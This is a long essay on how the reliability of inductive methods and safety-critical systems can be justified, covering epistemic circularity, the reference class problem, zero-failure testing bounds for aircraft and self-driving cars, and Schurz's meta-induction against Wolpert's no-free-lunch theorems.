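Unlike the inductivist's argument, the counter-inductivist's works only as long as his rule has a bad record. If counter-induction succeeded until most of its results were true, he would have to infer by his own rule that the next one would fail. He can therefore never recommend his rule on the ground that it has worked. Reliabilists can add that arguments of the same form need not be equally good. If induction is reliable and counter-induction is not, the inductive argument justifies its conclusion and the counter-inductive one doesn't, even if the counter-inductivist never finds this out.

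Alston himself came to find this kind of answer unsatisfying. He wrote in 1993 that it offers "a stone instead of bread", as the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Epistemic Circularity* recounts. The record of crystal-gazing can also be used to show that it is reliable, *if* it is reliable. People who ask whether a source is reliable want to know which sources to trust, and a conditional that holds for all of them doesn't help them decide.

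### A fuel gauge read ten times

In 2000, the philosopher Jonathan Vogel illustrated the problem with an example. Roxanne's car has a reliable fuel gauge, but she has never checked it and doesn't know whether it is reliable. One day the gauge reads "full", so she believes that the tank is full and notes that the gauge was right. She does this ten times, at various levels, without ever looking into the tank, and ends up with a record of ten correct readings out of ten.

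She could quantify her confidence with Laplace's rule of succession, which gives a probability of (*n* + 1)/(*n* + 2) that an event will happen again after *n* occurrences in a row. Ten correct readings give 11/12, or about 0.92, and a hundred give 0.99. But a gauge stuck at "full" would also have scored ten out of ten. Her result has a probability of 1 whether the gauge works or not, so by Bayes's theorem it should not change her confidence in the gauge.

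Now suppose she checks each reading with a dipstick, and that a working gauge agrees with the dipstick 95 percent of the time while a faulty gauge agrees half the time, independently on each occasion. Ten agreements in ten checks then have a probability of about 0.6 if the gauge works and 0.001 if it doesn't, so seeing them multiplies the odds that it works by about 600.

Roxanne's first procedure seems acceptable under reliabilism, because each step relies on her eyesight, the gauge or induction, all of which are reliable. Vogel concluded that reliabilism must be wrong. Stewart Cohen argued in 2002 that any theory on which a source can give people knowledge before they know it is reliable makes knowledge of reliability too easy to get. The obvious remedy is to require that they first know the source is reliable. But to learn this, they must know that some of its results are true, and for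 that they must rely on the same source or another one, whose reliability they must also know first. This is the ancient *problem of the criterion*, which threatens to make knowledge impossible. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy suggests that most philosophers, if they had to choose, would rather make knowledge too easy than impossible.

Bondy (2011) argues in *Against epistemic circularity* that track-record arguments of this kind never give anyone a reason to believe their conclusions. Somebody with a bad cold learns nothing by sniffing the milk, because sour milk would smell the same to her. Likewise, a source's record, checked only against that source, looks equally good whether or not the source is reliable. Bondy also suggests that reliabilists can escape Vogel's objection by denying that Roxanne's procedure is a reliable process. If 60 of 100 gauges work, people who check them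 as she does will approve all 100 and be wrong about 40.

The engineer's record is better than Roxanne's in one way, because people notice when a bridge that the engineer predicted would hold falls down. Ordinary induction could have had a terrible record, as counter-induction does. *Is Epistemic Circularity Bad?* draws a related distinction between believing that a witness is reliable solely because he says so, which it calls dogmatic, and critically using a rich body of his testimony to judge him, which it calls benign. A long testimony can at least contradict itself. But the engineer whose laws all change at midnight has the same past record as the ordinary engineer, so that record is evidence only against methods that would have done worse in the past.

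### Whether anyone has reason to doubt

Michael Bergmann tried to separate harmful circular reasoning from harmless by the reasoner's situation. In an example of his that Bondy quotes, a juror doubts whether a witness called Hank is trustworthy, but declares himself satisfied when another juror reports overhearing Hank claim to be trustworthy. Bergmann calls circularity *malignant* if the reasoner seriously doubts the source, or should, and *benign* otherwise, where serious doubt means at least withholding judgment.

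Roxanne is an awkward case because she has no doubts about her gauge. Bergmann's definition leaves room to say that she *should* have some, but the verdict then depends mostly on what "should" means. Bondy thinks the distinction between people with and without doubts makes no difference, and that even people without doubts ought to reject circular arguments. The distinction does fit the difference between a general worry and a specific one. Hume's argument gives an engineer no particular evidence against tests on steel, whereas a run of collapsed bridges would, and she could not then remove the doubt about her formulas by recalculating with them. A certifier is under a stricter requirement than the engineer, because the job is to withhold judgment on a new product until the evidence is in. By Bergmann's test, the certifier cannot rely on the product's own outputs to show that it works.

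### Methods that come out best by their own estimates

A circular argument may expose a bad method even if it cannot establish that a method is reliable. In *Immodest Inductive Methods* (1971), Lewis considers using an inductive method to estimate the accuracy of inductive methods, including itself. He calls a method *immodest* if, by its own estimates, no rival is more accurate. He compares such self-assessment to consumer magazines that rank consumer magazines. Readers cannot use the rankings to choose a magazine without first choosing one to trust.

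Lewis argues that a method deserves trust only if it is immodest, meaning that it does not estimate any rival to be more accurate than itself. Anyone who trusted a method that did would have to accept that estimate, and so should switch to the rival. But immodesty is not enough to make a method trustworthy. He borrows the example of a fortune-teller who looked into her crystal ball to learn whether crystal-gazing was reliable, and saw the answer "Yes".

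How much the test excludes depends on how one measures accuracy. Lewis applied it to a family of methods that the philosopher Rudolf Carnap had studied. Suppose that an engineer has loaded 30 joints and all of them held. Each method in the family adds λ imaginary joints to the sample, half of which held and half of which failed, and gives this probability that the next joint will hold:

(30 + λ/2) / (30 + λ)

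With λ = 2, the probability that the next joint will hold is 31/32, so the probability of failure is about 3 percent. A larger λ makes the estimate more cautious, and λ = 0 gives a probability of 1 that the joint will hold. Lewis proved that, for any given sample, exactly one method in the family is immodest by Carnap's measure of accuracy, which is based on squared errors in estimating how common each kind of thing is. When every case in the sample has come out the same way, that method is λ = 0, so thirty sound joints, or even one, would make the engineer certain about the next. Lewis thought this plainly unreasonable and preferred to give up Carnap's measure of accuracy rather than the demand for immodesty.

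Other measures let in far too many methods. Weather forecasters often use a penalty of (1 − *q*)² if the event happens and *q*² if it doesn't, where *q* is the probability they announced. Someone who believes that the true probability is *p* expects an average penalty of *p*(1 − *q*)² + (1 − *p*)*q*², which is smallest when *q* = *p*. Everybody therefore expects her own forecast to do best. For the joints after midnight, the expected penalties are:

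| Who is estimating | Forecast of 0.0002 | Forecast of 0.24 |
|---|---|---|
| Engineer with the ordinary law | 0.0002 | 0.058 |
| Engineer with the rival law | 0.240 | 0.182 |

Each engineer estimates that her own forecast is the more accurate, so immodesty cannot decide between them. (Gerhard Schurz's *meta-induction*, which *In Search for Optimal Methods* develops, compares methods by their observed records instead.)

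### Which cases to count

The view that a pump's failure rate is a fact, however it is assessed, faces a further difficulty, because the rate depends on which pumps we group it with. Suppose that a million joints of one type have been in service for fifty years and 200 have failed, a rate of 0.0002. Of the 50,000 near the sea, 100 failed, a rate of 0.002. Of the 500 near the sea that were welded in winter, 5 failed, a rate of 0.01. A joint in all three groups has no single failure rate. Philosophers call the question of which group to use the *reference class problem*. If we narrow the group to that joint alone, the rate is either 0 or 1.

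The nineteenth-century logician John Venn made a similar point about an example from his contemporary W. S. Jevons, in a passage that the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy quotes. Someone has seen one shark accompanied by a pilot fish and wants the odds that the next shark will have one too. One sighting is not enough to determine whether the latitude, season and species of shark have to be the same. Engineers separate joints near the sea from joints inland because chemists have accepted laws about salt and corrosion.

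Methods of forming beliefs raise the same problem. Goldman noticed that one can describe a process so narrowly that it happens only once, which makes it either perfectly reliable or perfectly unreliable. He thought people ordinarily describe processes broadly, but he could not say exactly how broadly. Bondy's reply to Vogel's objection depends on how broadly the process is described. "Checking gauges by their own readings" is an unreliable process, but "checking *Roxanne's* gauge by its own readings" gives the right answer every time. Likewise, the method by which physicists accepted Hooke's law has one success rate across all of science, another in mechanics, and perhaps a third for the stiffness of metals.

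Externalists can accept all this, because relativity to a class of cases is different from relativity to a method of choosing hypotheses. The ordinary engineer and her rival can both count the failures near the sea and get 100. Externalists could also avoid classes by treating reliability as a *propensity*, a physical tendency of this particular joint to fail under given conditions. But someone still has to specify the conditions, and if the laws of physics are deterministic, the probability of failure under completely specified conditions is again 0 or 1.

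### Defining reliability without a method

Goldman wanted to explain justification without using *epistemic* terms, such as "knows" or "shows that". He counted "true" and "causes" as non-epistemic, but "probable" as both. It is non-epistemic when it refers to a frequency or propensity, and epistemic when it refers to how strongly evidence supports a claim. If the standard definitions of reliability use "probability" in the first sense, then once the cases or conditions are specified, the definitions don't mention any method of choosing hypotheses. The same is true for the reliability of a selection method. In that case, the radical view is wrong about what reliability is. If the definitions use the second sense, externalism does not refute the radical view.

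Externalism helps much less with assessment. A certifier might receive two reports on the same joints, one from each engineer. Both engineers could truthfully tell her that their figure is justified if their method is reliable. She has to find out before the end of next year which method is reliable, and she will need a method of her own to do it.

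## The view that tests and track records need no laws

The certifier could also put both reports aside and test some joints herself. If she puts several thousand under the load they will bear in service and none breaks, she can justify calling them reliable without citing Hooke's law or the bell curve. Most people trust aircraft in a similar way. Few passengers could explain what keeps an airliner in the air, and they would board just as readily if physicists revised the explanation. They fly because airliners very rarely crash. On this view, an assessor can treat any system as a *black box*, giving it inputs and checking what comes out without asking how it works.

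One advantage of this view is that a failure counts against a system whatever caused it, even a mistake in the theory behind the design. Another is that it can be applied to software, for which there is often no such theory to calculate with. Littlewood and Strigini contrast software with mechanical engineering in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems* (1993). A mechanical engineer can partly choose how reliable a part will be, and can make it much stronger than ordinary loads require. Software usually fails because of a particular, non-obvious combination of events, so passing a harsh test doesn't show that it will pass a mild one.

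### What a run without failures supports

Assume that each joint fails its test with the same probability *p*, independently of the others. The probability that *n* joints all hold is then (1 − *p*)ⁿ. The certifier looks for the value of *p* that would make such a clean run a 5 percent fluke:

(1 − *p*)ⁿ = 0.05, so *p* = 1 − 0.05^(1/*n*) ≈ 3/*n*

The approximation works because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is close to −3. This value of *p* is the 95 percent upper bound on the failure probability. Thirty sound joints give a bound of 9.5 percent, and she would need about 15,000 to support the engineer's figure of 2 in 10,000. Higher confidence requires more trials without a failure. To support a failure probability of 1 in 1,000 at 99 percent confidence, a system must meet about 4,600 demands (occasions on which it has to act) without failing, because 0.999 to the power of 4,600 is about 0.01.

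Here, "95 percent confidence" means that if the true failure rate were above the bound, a test of this length would have had at most a 5 percent chance of producing no failures (Zhao, Salako and colleagues, 2020, *Assessing Safety-Critical Systems from Operational Testing*). This is different from a 95 percent probability that the joints meet the bound, which nobody can calculate without a prior.

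The formula assumes that the test results are independent, even though it uses no materials science. Suppose the 4,600 tests were run in 46 daily sessions of 100, and anything bad enough to break one joint, such as a poor delivery of steel, would break every joint in that day's session. The certifier would then have only 46 independent results, and her 99 percent bound would rise from 1 in 1,000 to nearly 1 in 10. *The Unnecessity of Assuming Statistically Independent Tests in Bayesian Software Reliability Assessments* (2022) argues more generally that, in the worst case, ignoring even slight correlations between failures can lead to dangerously optimistic claims.

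### A billion hours

Civil airliners usually have to meet a requirement of less than one catastrophic failure in a billion hours of flight. Littlewood and Strigini note that this still leaves about a 1 in 10 chance of such a failure in a fleet of 1,000 aircraft over thirty years, and an aircraft has many critical systems. By the formula above, a tester would need about 3 billion failure-free hours to support the one-in-a-billion figure at 95 percent confidence, which is about 340,000 years for one aircraft, or 340 years for a thousand of them flying day and night.

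Littlewood and Strigini get a similarly discouraging answer with Bayesian statistics. They assume that a program fails at a constant but unknown rate λ, so that it survives *t*₀ hours with probability e^(−λ*t*₀). An observer who gave every value of λ equal weight beforehand will, after *t*₀ hours without failure, weight the values like this:

p(λ | no failures in *t*₀) = *t*₀ e^(−λ*t*₀)

To predict the next *t* hours, she averages the probability of surviving them, e^(−λ*t*), over all values of λ:

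P(survive *t* more hours) = ∫₀^∞ e^(−λ*t*) *t*₀ e^(−λ*t*₀) dλ = *t*₀ / (*t*₀ + *t*)

When *t* equals *t*₀, the answer is ½. A program that has run for 1,000 hours without failing therefore has an even chance of running for another 1,000 hours, and about a one-in-a-million chance of running for another billion.

The even odds depend on the equal weights. With weights proportional to 1/√λ, another common way to represent ignorance, the chance would be 71 percent. Littlewood and Strigini call their choice of equal weights rather unrealistic, so they also ask what an observer would have to believe beforehand to conclude, after 1,000 hours of testing, that a program has an even chance of lasting a million hours. In one of their examples, the observer must already have put that chance at 46 percent, so the test raised it by four percentage points.

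NASA researchers Butler and Finelli reached the same conclusion in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*. They consider a system with a one-in-a-billion chance of failing on a ten-hour flight. With ten copies on test, the first failure would take 114,155 years on average to appear, and with 10,000 copies it would take 114 years. Testing can go faster if the system rarely has to act. If it received one input a month and a computer could test each input in a tenth of a second, the wait would shrink to 16 days, but flight-control software handles ten or more inputs a second.

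Engineers usually reach such figures through *redundancy*, providing spare components that can do the same job. In an example from Butler and Finelli, three teams write separate programs, each of which gives a wrong answer once in a million runs, and the system follows the majority. If the programs err independently, two or more will err together only about three times in a trillion runs. But feasible tests cannot establish independence at this level. Suppose each program fails once in 100,000 hours, and joint failures happen once in 10 million hours. Joint failures would then be a thousand times as common as independence implies, but a century of testing would probably reveal none. When John Knight and Nancy Leveson ran 27 versions of one program on a million inputs, they found far more joint errors than independence would produce.

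Hardware components can also fail together. *When Failure is an Option* (Downer, 2009) describes a British Airways 747 that lost all four engines over the Indian Ocean in 1982 after flying through volcanic ash, a hazard nobody had considered. The industry had thought all four failing so unlikely that it taught pilots to treat any sign of it as an instrument fault.

None of this casts doubt on the record of air travel, but that record accumulated after regulators had let the aircraft fly, so they could not have used it in their decision. The records of older types are relevant if the new type is similar enough. Littlewood and Strigini point out that nobody has a convincing measure of similarity for software, and they ask whether building an automatic landing system is like building the computer that moves the wing flaps and rudder.

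### Adding what people believed before the test

An assessor can shorten a test by combining it with other evidence. But to do this with Bayes's theorem, she must give a prior weight to every possible failure rate, and when a test produces no failures, the result depends heavily on weights that she may be unable to justify. With *conservative Bayesian inference*, which Zhao and colleagues apply to self-driving cars, she states only the part of her prior belief that she can defend, and the method finds the least favourable prior consistent with it.

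Their example starts from American human drivers, who in 2013 had a fatality rate of 1.09 × 10⁻⁸ per mile. Call this rate *p*. An assessor wants to show that a self-driving car is at least as safe. Before any road tests she is 90 percent confident that its rate is no more than a hundredth of that, or ε = 1.09 × 10⁻¹⁰, perhaps because a simple, separately checked safety system can stop the car when the main software goes wrong. In the least favourable case, the whole 90 percent sits at ε. The remaining 10 percent sits just above *p*, where the car is too dangerous but as hard as possible to catch. After *n* miles without a fatality, the odds that the car meets the target are approximately:

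(0.9 / 0.1) × e^((*p* − ε)*n*)

For 95 percent confidence these odds must reach 19 to 1, so *n* = ln(19/9) / (*p* − ε), or about 69 million miles. The classical formula, which ignores the assessor's prior belief, requires 275 million. If she had started with only 10 percent confidence that the car met the engineering goal, she would need 476 million miles, more than the classical formula requires. She can never justify claiming a rate below ε, however far the car drives, because her prior belief gives her no grounds for it.

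The strong prior reduces the driving needed by about 200 million miles, but the assessor has to base it on evidence other than that driving. She could use proofs about the safety system, simulations, or how often similar systems with similar proofs turned out to be sound. The first two again require a model of how the car works. The third is another track record, so she must again judge whether the systems are similar enough.

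Rushby, Littlewood and Strigini propose that aviation already works roughly like this. In *Evaluating the Assessment of Software Fault-Freeness* (2014), they suppose that inspecting requirements and code gives certifiers a probability *q* that the software has no dangerous faults at all. If *f* is its chance of failing on any one flight when it does have faults, it will survive *n* flights with probability:

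*q* + (1 − *q*)(1 − *f*)ⁿ

The first term does not shrink as flights accumulate. With *q* = 0.99, the software has at least a 99 percent chance of never failing, even over the hundreds of millions of flights that all aircraft of one type may make. Test flights provide evidence about the second term. There may be only a thousand or so before certification, but regulators then need confidence only in the first few months of a small fleet. If those months go well, they give regulators confidence in the next few months of a larger fleet. Rushby and colleagues offered this as a theory to test, partly by asking certifiers whether they found it plausible.

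Bishop, Povyakalo and Strigini (2022) report in *Bootstrapping confidence in future safety from past safe operation* that Western aviation regulators ask developers to show that they followed good practices, but do not ask for statistical evidence that design faults are rare enough. Britain's nuclear regulator asks for good practice and independent checks, including statistical tests, though usually for systems with less extreme requirements.

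The gradual approach can also be slow. In *How to reason about Risk, given Inevitable Doubt* (2024), the same three researchers consider an assessor who is 80 percent confident that a system fails at most once in 100,000 demands. She needs about 1,000 demands without an accident before she can put the chance of an accident on the next demand at 1 in 10,000 at most.

### A batch that already exists

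A claim about objects already in the warehouse needs much less. Suppose the warehouse holds 10,000 joints and the certifier picks 300 with a random-number generator. She loads these to 400 MPa and none breaks. If 100 of the 10,000 were too weak to pass, there would have been less than a 5 percent chance that her sample included none of them. She can therefore say, with 95 percent confidence, that fewer than 100 of the joints would have failed that test.

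All the probability in this argument comes from the random draw, so it does not require that weak joints occur independently or that strengths follow any particular curve. The certifier must still trust that the generator gave every joint the same chance of being drawn. That is a claim about a physical device, but a modest one that she can check in several ways. The engineer with the ordinary law of steel and the engineer with the rival law would both accept her result. This case is probably the best counterexample to the idea that every reliability figure depends on the laws one accepts.

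The conclusion is also of limited use, because it covers only what the joints would have done on the day of the test. People who cross the bridge in January want to know how the joints will behave then, and a random sample taken in December cannot include that behavior. An aircraft maker likewise cannot sample next year's flights.

### Shuffling the past with the future

*Conformal prediction*, a technique for putting error margins on the output of machine-learning models, shows how little one must assume to draw conclusions about future cases from past tests. Suppose a model of any kind predicts the strengths of 99 joints, and engineers then break the joints and record how far off each prediction was. If every ordering of these errors and the error for a hundredth joint is equally probable, each error is equally likely to be the largest, so the new one has at most a 1 in 100 chance of exceeding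 all the previous ones. More generally, a new error has at most a *k*/(*n* + 1) chance of being larger than the *k*th largest of *n* earlier errors.

The guarantee holds whether the model is a law of physics, a neural network or a guess, though a poor model produces wide margins. It needs far fewer assumptions than the calculation for the steel joint, which relied on a bell curve and a value for the standard deviation. It still requires *exchangeability*, the assumption that tested and future cases could be shuffled in this way. Littlewood and Strigini's even odds also rely on this assumption. Bruno de Finetti, an Italian statistician, proved in the 1930s that anyone who regards an endless series of trials as exchangeable must reason as if the trials were independent with an unknown failure rate.

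Goodman's puzzle applies here too. Suppose the weakest of 99 joints tested in December has a strength of 375 MPa, and a hundredth joint is tested in January. If *strengths* are exchangeable, the new joint has a 99 percent chance of being at least that strong. If *grengths* are exchangeable, it has a 99 percent chance of having a grength of at least 375 MPa, which after midnight means a strength of at least 255 MPa. The theorem applies equally well to both quantities, so the certifier has to decide which one to treat as exchangeable.

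Conditions can change in ways that affect safety. According to Loupia's *Waymo affirme avoir évité 841 blessures en 271 millions de miles* (2026), Waymo's robotaxis had driven 271 million miles without a human driver by September 2026, close to the 275 million in the classical calculation. Even with no fatalities over that distance, the calculation would apply only if the cars and the conditions had stayed the same throughout, and developers keep updating their software. The record on ordinary crashes is good. An independent study covering about 50 million miles found 1.28 crashes per million miles, against 4.06 for human drivers, according to TechSpot's *Waymo robotaxis crashed 68% less often than human drivers* (2026).

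In November 2026, California regulators nevertheless called the cars an "imminent hazard" after repeated incidents in freeway construction zones, and Waymo paused driverless freeway rides nationwide (Sataua 2026, *Waymo says its robotaxis crash far less than humans*). The regulators and the study could both be right, because construction zones, like the joints near the sea, may have a much higher rate of trouble than average.

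Statisticians can discount an old record instead of discarding it. Aghazadeh-Chakherlou, Khastgir and Zhao (2026), in *Reusing Operational Evidence After Context Changes*, imagine a self-driving car that has driven in one city through autumn and winter and will now drive there in spring and summer. They assume 90 percent confidence that the new season is no more dangerous, since bad conditions make up 9 percent of its driving situations rather than 14 percent. Even so, 1,000 situations without a failure in the old season count for only about as much as 120 in the new one. Somebody also had to know that rain and darkness are bad conditions to calculate these percentages.

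### Deciding what to count

Someone also has to decide whether a test ended in failure. This is easy when a joint snaps. It is harder for a safety monitor that brakes a self-driving car when it detects danger, as Salako and Muhammad (2026) explain in *The Impact of Operational-Data Fidelity when Assessing Safety-Critical Autonomous-Vehicle Software*. If the monitor brakes and nothing happens, the braking may have prevented a crash or may have been a false alarm. To find out, analysts have to reconstruct what the car and everybody around it would have done without the braking, which requires a model of how vehicles and people move. Scoring the test then depends on a theory, even if nobody examined the car's internal workings.

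This problem matters more as computers get faster. Littlewood and Strigini, looking back at their earlier paper in *Validation of ultra-high dependability…* (2011), report that engineers can now run far more simulated tests. The main doubts then shift to whether the simulation is faithful and whether the procedure that marks each answer right or wrong can be trusted.

These decisions are difficult even for a very physical test, such as the bird test for jet engines. Birds sometimes fly into engines, so the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) requires makers of new engines to fire dead birds into them. Downer (2009) describes the procedure in *Epistemological Chicken*. Engineers bolt the engine to an outdoor stand, run it at full climbing speed and shoot in a 4-pound bird, or an 8-pound one if the engine is very large. They also fire a volley of eight 1.5-pound birds and another of sixteen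 3-ounce birds. The engine fails if it catches fire, breaks apart or cannot be shut down afterwards. With the smaller birds, it also fails if it loses more than a quarter of its power.

The FAA can order a bird-strike test repeated if it judges that something "unrepresentative" happened. It may allow a retest if an engine failed because two birds hit the same blade, or require one if an engine passed because the birds missed the designated spots. These rulings are sensible, but they require a view about which strikes are typical, and the test was supposed to make such views unnecessary.

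The choice of bird requires similar judgments. The FAA specifies the weight but not the species, and engineers often use chickens, which are cheap, though aircraft rarely hit them in flight. The FAA prefers freshly killed birds because frozen ones might contain lumps of ice. Small differences in a bird's volume or density can change the damage considerably. After an American Airlines engine swallowed a cormorant in 2004, the airline's spokesperson said that cormorants are meatier and bonier than other birds. Real flocks can also be much larger than the sixteen small birds used in the test. One airliner left 430 dead starlings on a runway in Dallas. The test includes no volley of large birds, although geese fly in flocks and Canada geese probably brought down US Airways Flight 1549 in the Hudson River in January 2009.

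Downer concludes that an unbridgeable gap separates every laboratory test from the world. This seems too strong if it means that tests tell us little, and he himself calls the safety record of modern air travel indisputable. Airliner engines routinely ingest birds and the planes keep flying, which is better evidence about bird strikes in flight than any number of test-stand trials with chickens. But for an engine type that has not yet flown, the only evidence is from the test stand and from its resemblance to older engines.

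Downer also remarks that a white engine differs slightly from a blue one. Engineers don't repeat the bird test for every colour because the physics they accept implies that paint makes no difference to how a fan blade breaks. A tester who refused to rely on any of that physics would have no grounds for ignoring the paint or the date, and would have to treat every flight as the first of its kind.

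## The view that a method can be proved best without being proved reliable

A certifier who cannot show that her selection method will work might still show that no other method would do better. This is a weaker claim, since the best method may still be unreliable. But it might follow from mathematics alone, without any premise about how the future resembles the past, and then the argument for it would not be circular.

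Hans Reichenbach, a German philosopher of science, proposed such an argument in the 1930s. Suppose that an engineer wants to know what proportion of joints fail in the long run. Reichenbach's rule tells her to take the proportion she has observed, expect it to persist, and correct it as more results come in. He compared the resulting figure to a bet on a horse, since a bettor acts as though the horse will win without knowing that it will. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy sets out his case for the rule, which comes to this:

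1. As testing goes on, the proportion of failures either settles towards a limit or never settles.
2. If it settles, the rule will eventually get as close to the limit as the engineer likes.
3. If it never settles, there is no limit for any method to find.
4. The rule therefore succeeds if any method can.

One weakness is that Reichenbach's guarantee concerns only where a rule's estimates eventually settle. After 30 joints are tested without a failure, his rule puts the failure rate at 0. Another rule might add 3/*n* to the observed rate after *n* tests, which gives 10 percent, and a third might add 15/*n*, which gives 50 percent. All three rules approach the same limit, because the additions shrink toward zero as *n* grows. For any failure rate, some rule with the same guarantee gives that rate today. Reichenbach chose his rule because it was the easiest to use, and he accepted that ease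 of use has no bearing on truth.

The argument also overlooks ways of predicting successfully when a frequency has no limit. If one joint holds, the next two break, the next four hold, the next eight break, and so on, the proportion of failures swings between about one third and two thirds for ever, yet anyone who spots the pattern can predict every result. Reichenbach answered that such a person would have a high rate of correct predictions, which induction would reveal. He never worked out how one rule could track both the joints and the people predicting them.

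### Betting on the forecasters

The philosopher Gerhard Schurz distinguishes induction about events, which he calls *object-induction*, from induction about methods, which he calls *meta-induction*. He claims to prove optimality only for meta-induction. The proof uses results from a branch of machine learning that studies prediction with expert advice.

The obvious form of meta-induction, copying whichever method has the best record so far, can fail badly. Suppose that one forecaster always says "hold" and another always says "break". In the worst case, the joints do the opposite of whatever the current leader predicts. The copier is then wrong every time, although one of the two forecasters must be right at least half the time. Sterkenburg, in *The Meta-Inductive Justification of Induction*, explains that no strategy limited to definite yes-or-no predictions can avoid this. The solution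 is to hedge by predicting a number between 0 and 1.

The version that Schurz recommends in *In Search for Optimal Methods* works like this:

1. In each round, collect a prediction from every *accessible* method, meaning every method whose predictions and past record the forecaster can see.
2. Give each method a weight of e^(−η*L*), where *L* is its total loss so far and η is a number that controls how quickly the weights respond.
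3. Predict the weighted average of the methods' predictions.
4. Observe what happens, add to each method's loss, and repeat.

The loss in each round must lie between 0 and 1, and it must be *convex*, which means that an average of several predictions never does worse than the average of their losses. The distance between the prediction and the outcome meets both conditions. There must also be finitely many methods. If *N* methods compete over *T* rounds, the forecaster's total loss then exceeds that of the best method by at most

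√(*T* ln *N* / 2)

The proof is short. The weights add up to *N* at the start. Whenever the forecaster loses an amount ℓ, their sum shrinks to at most e^(−ηℓ + η²/8) times its previous value. But the sum can never fall below the weight of the best method, e^(−η*L**), where *L** is that method's total loss. The forecaster therefore cannot lose much unless the best method does too, and comparing the two limits on the sum gives

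forecaster's loss − *L** ≤ (ln *N*)/η + η*T*/8

The right-hand side is smallest when η = √(8 ln *N* / *T*), which yields the bound.

With 10 methods and 10,000 rounds, η is about 0.043. A method that has lost 100 more than the leader has only about 1.4 percent of the leader's weight. The bound is about 107, or 0.011 per round. This shortfall, which researchers call *regret*, stays within the bound in any possible world, including one where a clairvoyant competes and one where events conspire against the forecaster. (If nobody knows in advance how many rounds there will be, Schurz's version of the bound allows about 0.027 per round.)

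A forecaster who must give a definite answer can instead pick a method at random, with probabilities equal to the weights. The loss then need not be convex, but the bound applies only to the expected loss, and only if events do not depend on the random choices. Schurz holds that an answer to Hume cannot rely on that condition, because it assumes something about the world. He proposes a group of forecasters who divide their yes-or-no predictions in proportion to the weights, so that their average is close to the hedged prediction.

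Some losses allow much tighter bounds. If a forecaster's penalty is the negative logarithm of the probability she gave to what happened, she can keep her total penalty no more than ln 10, or about 2.3, above that of the best of ten methods, however many rounds she plays. Sterkenburg shows that the weighted mix in this case comes from applying Bayes's theorem to the methods with equal prior probabilities.

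### Eight answers for three joints

David Wolpert's *no-free-lunch theorems* seem to contradict this view. *No Free Lunch Theorem, Inductive Skepticism, and the Optimality of Meta-Induction* (Schurz 2016) describes their main result as a more radical form of Hume's argument. According to this result, every computable method of prediction has the same expected success if all possible worlds are equally probable.

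Suppose an engineer has tested all but three joints. Each of the three will hold or break, so there are eight possible patterns. One forecaster predicts that all three will hold, and another predicts that all three will break.

| What the three joints do | Number of patterns | Correct answers from "all hold" | Correct answers from "all break" |
|---|---|---|---|
| All hold | 1 | 3 | 0 |
| Two hold | 3 | 2 | 1 |
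| One holds | 3 | 1 | 2 |
| All break | 1 | 0 | 3 |
| Average over the eight patterns | | 1.5 | 1.5 |

Any other way of predicting also averages 1.5, because each joint holds in exactly four of the eight patterns. The earlier test results don't change this average, since they are compatible with every pattern for the last three joints.

The two theorems are consistent because they concern different quantities. Suppose that all patterns of 10,000 results are equally probable and that ten unrelated methods compete. Each method will get 5,000 predictions right on average, and so will the forecaster who mixes them. But the most successful of the ten will typically get about 5,077 right by luck. The forecaster's average regret is therefore about 77, which is within the bound of 107, even though she does no better on average than if she had tossed a coin.

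The remaining dispute is about why anyone should treat all patterns as equally probable. This assumption rules out learning. If three joints have held, the patterns "hold, hold, hold, hold" and "hold, hold, hold, break" are still equally probable, so the fourth joint has an even chance of breaking. Treating all *proportions* of sound joints as equally probable at the start leads instead to Laplace's rule, which gives the fourth joint a 4 in 5 chance of holding.

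Wolpert (2021), in *The Implications of the No-Free-Lunch Theorems for Meta-induction*, denies that his theorems depend on equal probabilities. One can average over all possible priors instead of all possible patterns, and still no method comes out ahead, because a method that beats another under some priors must do correspondingly worse under the rest. Schurz (2023), in *Meta-induction as a solution to the no free lunch theorem*, replies that an even average over priors is itself a prior over priors. If every probability between 0 and 1 that a pattern holds counts equally, the average is ½, which restores the original assumption of equal probabilities. Schurz seems right, since equal weights are as much a choice as any others.

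Schurz adds that the equal-probability assumption gives zero probability to all the infinite sequences of events in which meta-induction does better than inferior methods. There are uncountably many such sequences, and they are the only ones in which intelligent prediction can succeed. A forecaster who uses the weighted mix will do well in these sequences and cannot do much worse than the best available method in any others. This is a good reason to use the mix, but it is not evidence that the actual world follows one of the favourable sequences.

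Wolpert accepts the regret theorem but says that standard Bayesian decision theory gives no reason to prefer a method because of it. He calls it a "head-to-head" result, one that compares two methods world by world instead of comparing their averages. He also proves that for any method there are priors under which it does worse than guessing and a method built to do the opposite does better. Schurz responds that the optimality theorem covers only accessible methods. Once the forecaster can see the opposite method's predictions, she will start to follow them whenever they succeed. Wolpert's more practical objection is harder to answer. Scientists compare only a few theories at a time and do not change their minds after every measurement, so a theorem about constantly updated mixtures provides little support for what they do.

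### From the mix back to the laws

The theorem alone does not support Hooke's law, or even ordinary induction. Schurz therefore adds that scientific induction has so far predicted better than soothsaying, astrology and religious divination, so the weighted mix now gives it more weight. Because the mix is justified without relying on induction, the argument for induction from its track record, which was rule-circular, now has independent support.

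Sterkenburg thinks this argument achieves a lot but has gaps. The mix may give science more weight than any rival and still yield different predictions from science. If science has ten times the weight of each of thirty rivals, the rivals together still have three quarters of the total. For the mix to agree with science, science must therefore have been far more successful than all its rivals combined. Even then, the argument justifies following science only for now, because the weights may change later. That would be enough for a weather forecaster, who can update every day, but not for a bridge designer, who has to choose her formulas once for a structure that will stand for a century.

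Schurz (2024), in *Meta-inductive Justification of Inductive Generalizations*, tries to extend the argument from predictions about what comes next to general laws. But Henderson (2023), in *Crossing Levels*, questions whether any justification carries over from meta-induction to ordinary induction, and *Identification and indetermination in the meta inductive approach to induction* finds obstacles to that step even if one accepts the optimality theorem in full. The theorem also does not explain the success of science, as the philosopher Igor Douven pointed out and Sterkenburg (2021) discusses in *On Explaining the Success of Induction*.

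The ordinary law of steel and its rival give identical predictions until midnight at the end of next year, so they have identical weights until then. If they are the only two methods in the pool, the mix gives the first joint tested in January a failure probability of about 0.12, halfway between the ordinary law's 0.0002 and the rival's 0.24. With logarithmic losses, 17 sound joints in a row then reduce the rival's weight to less than 1 percent. If the rival is right, a single broken joint will usually give it nearly all the weight. The forecaster learns quickly, but only from joints tested after that midnight, and the engineer needed her answer before then.

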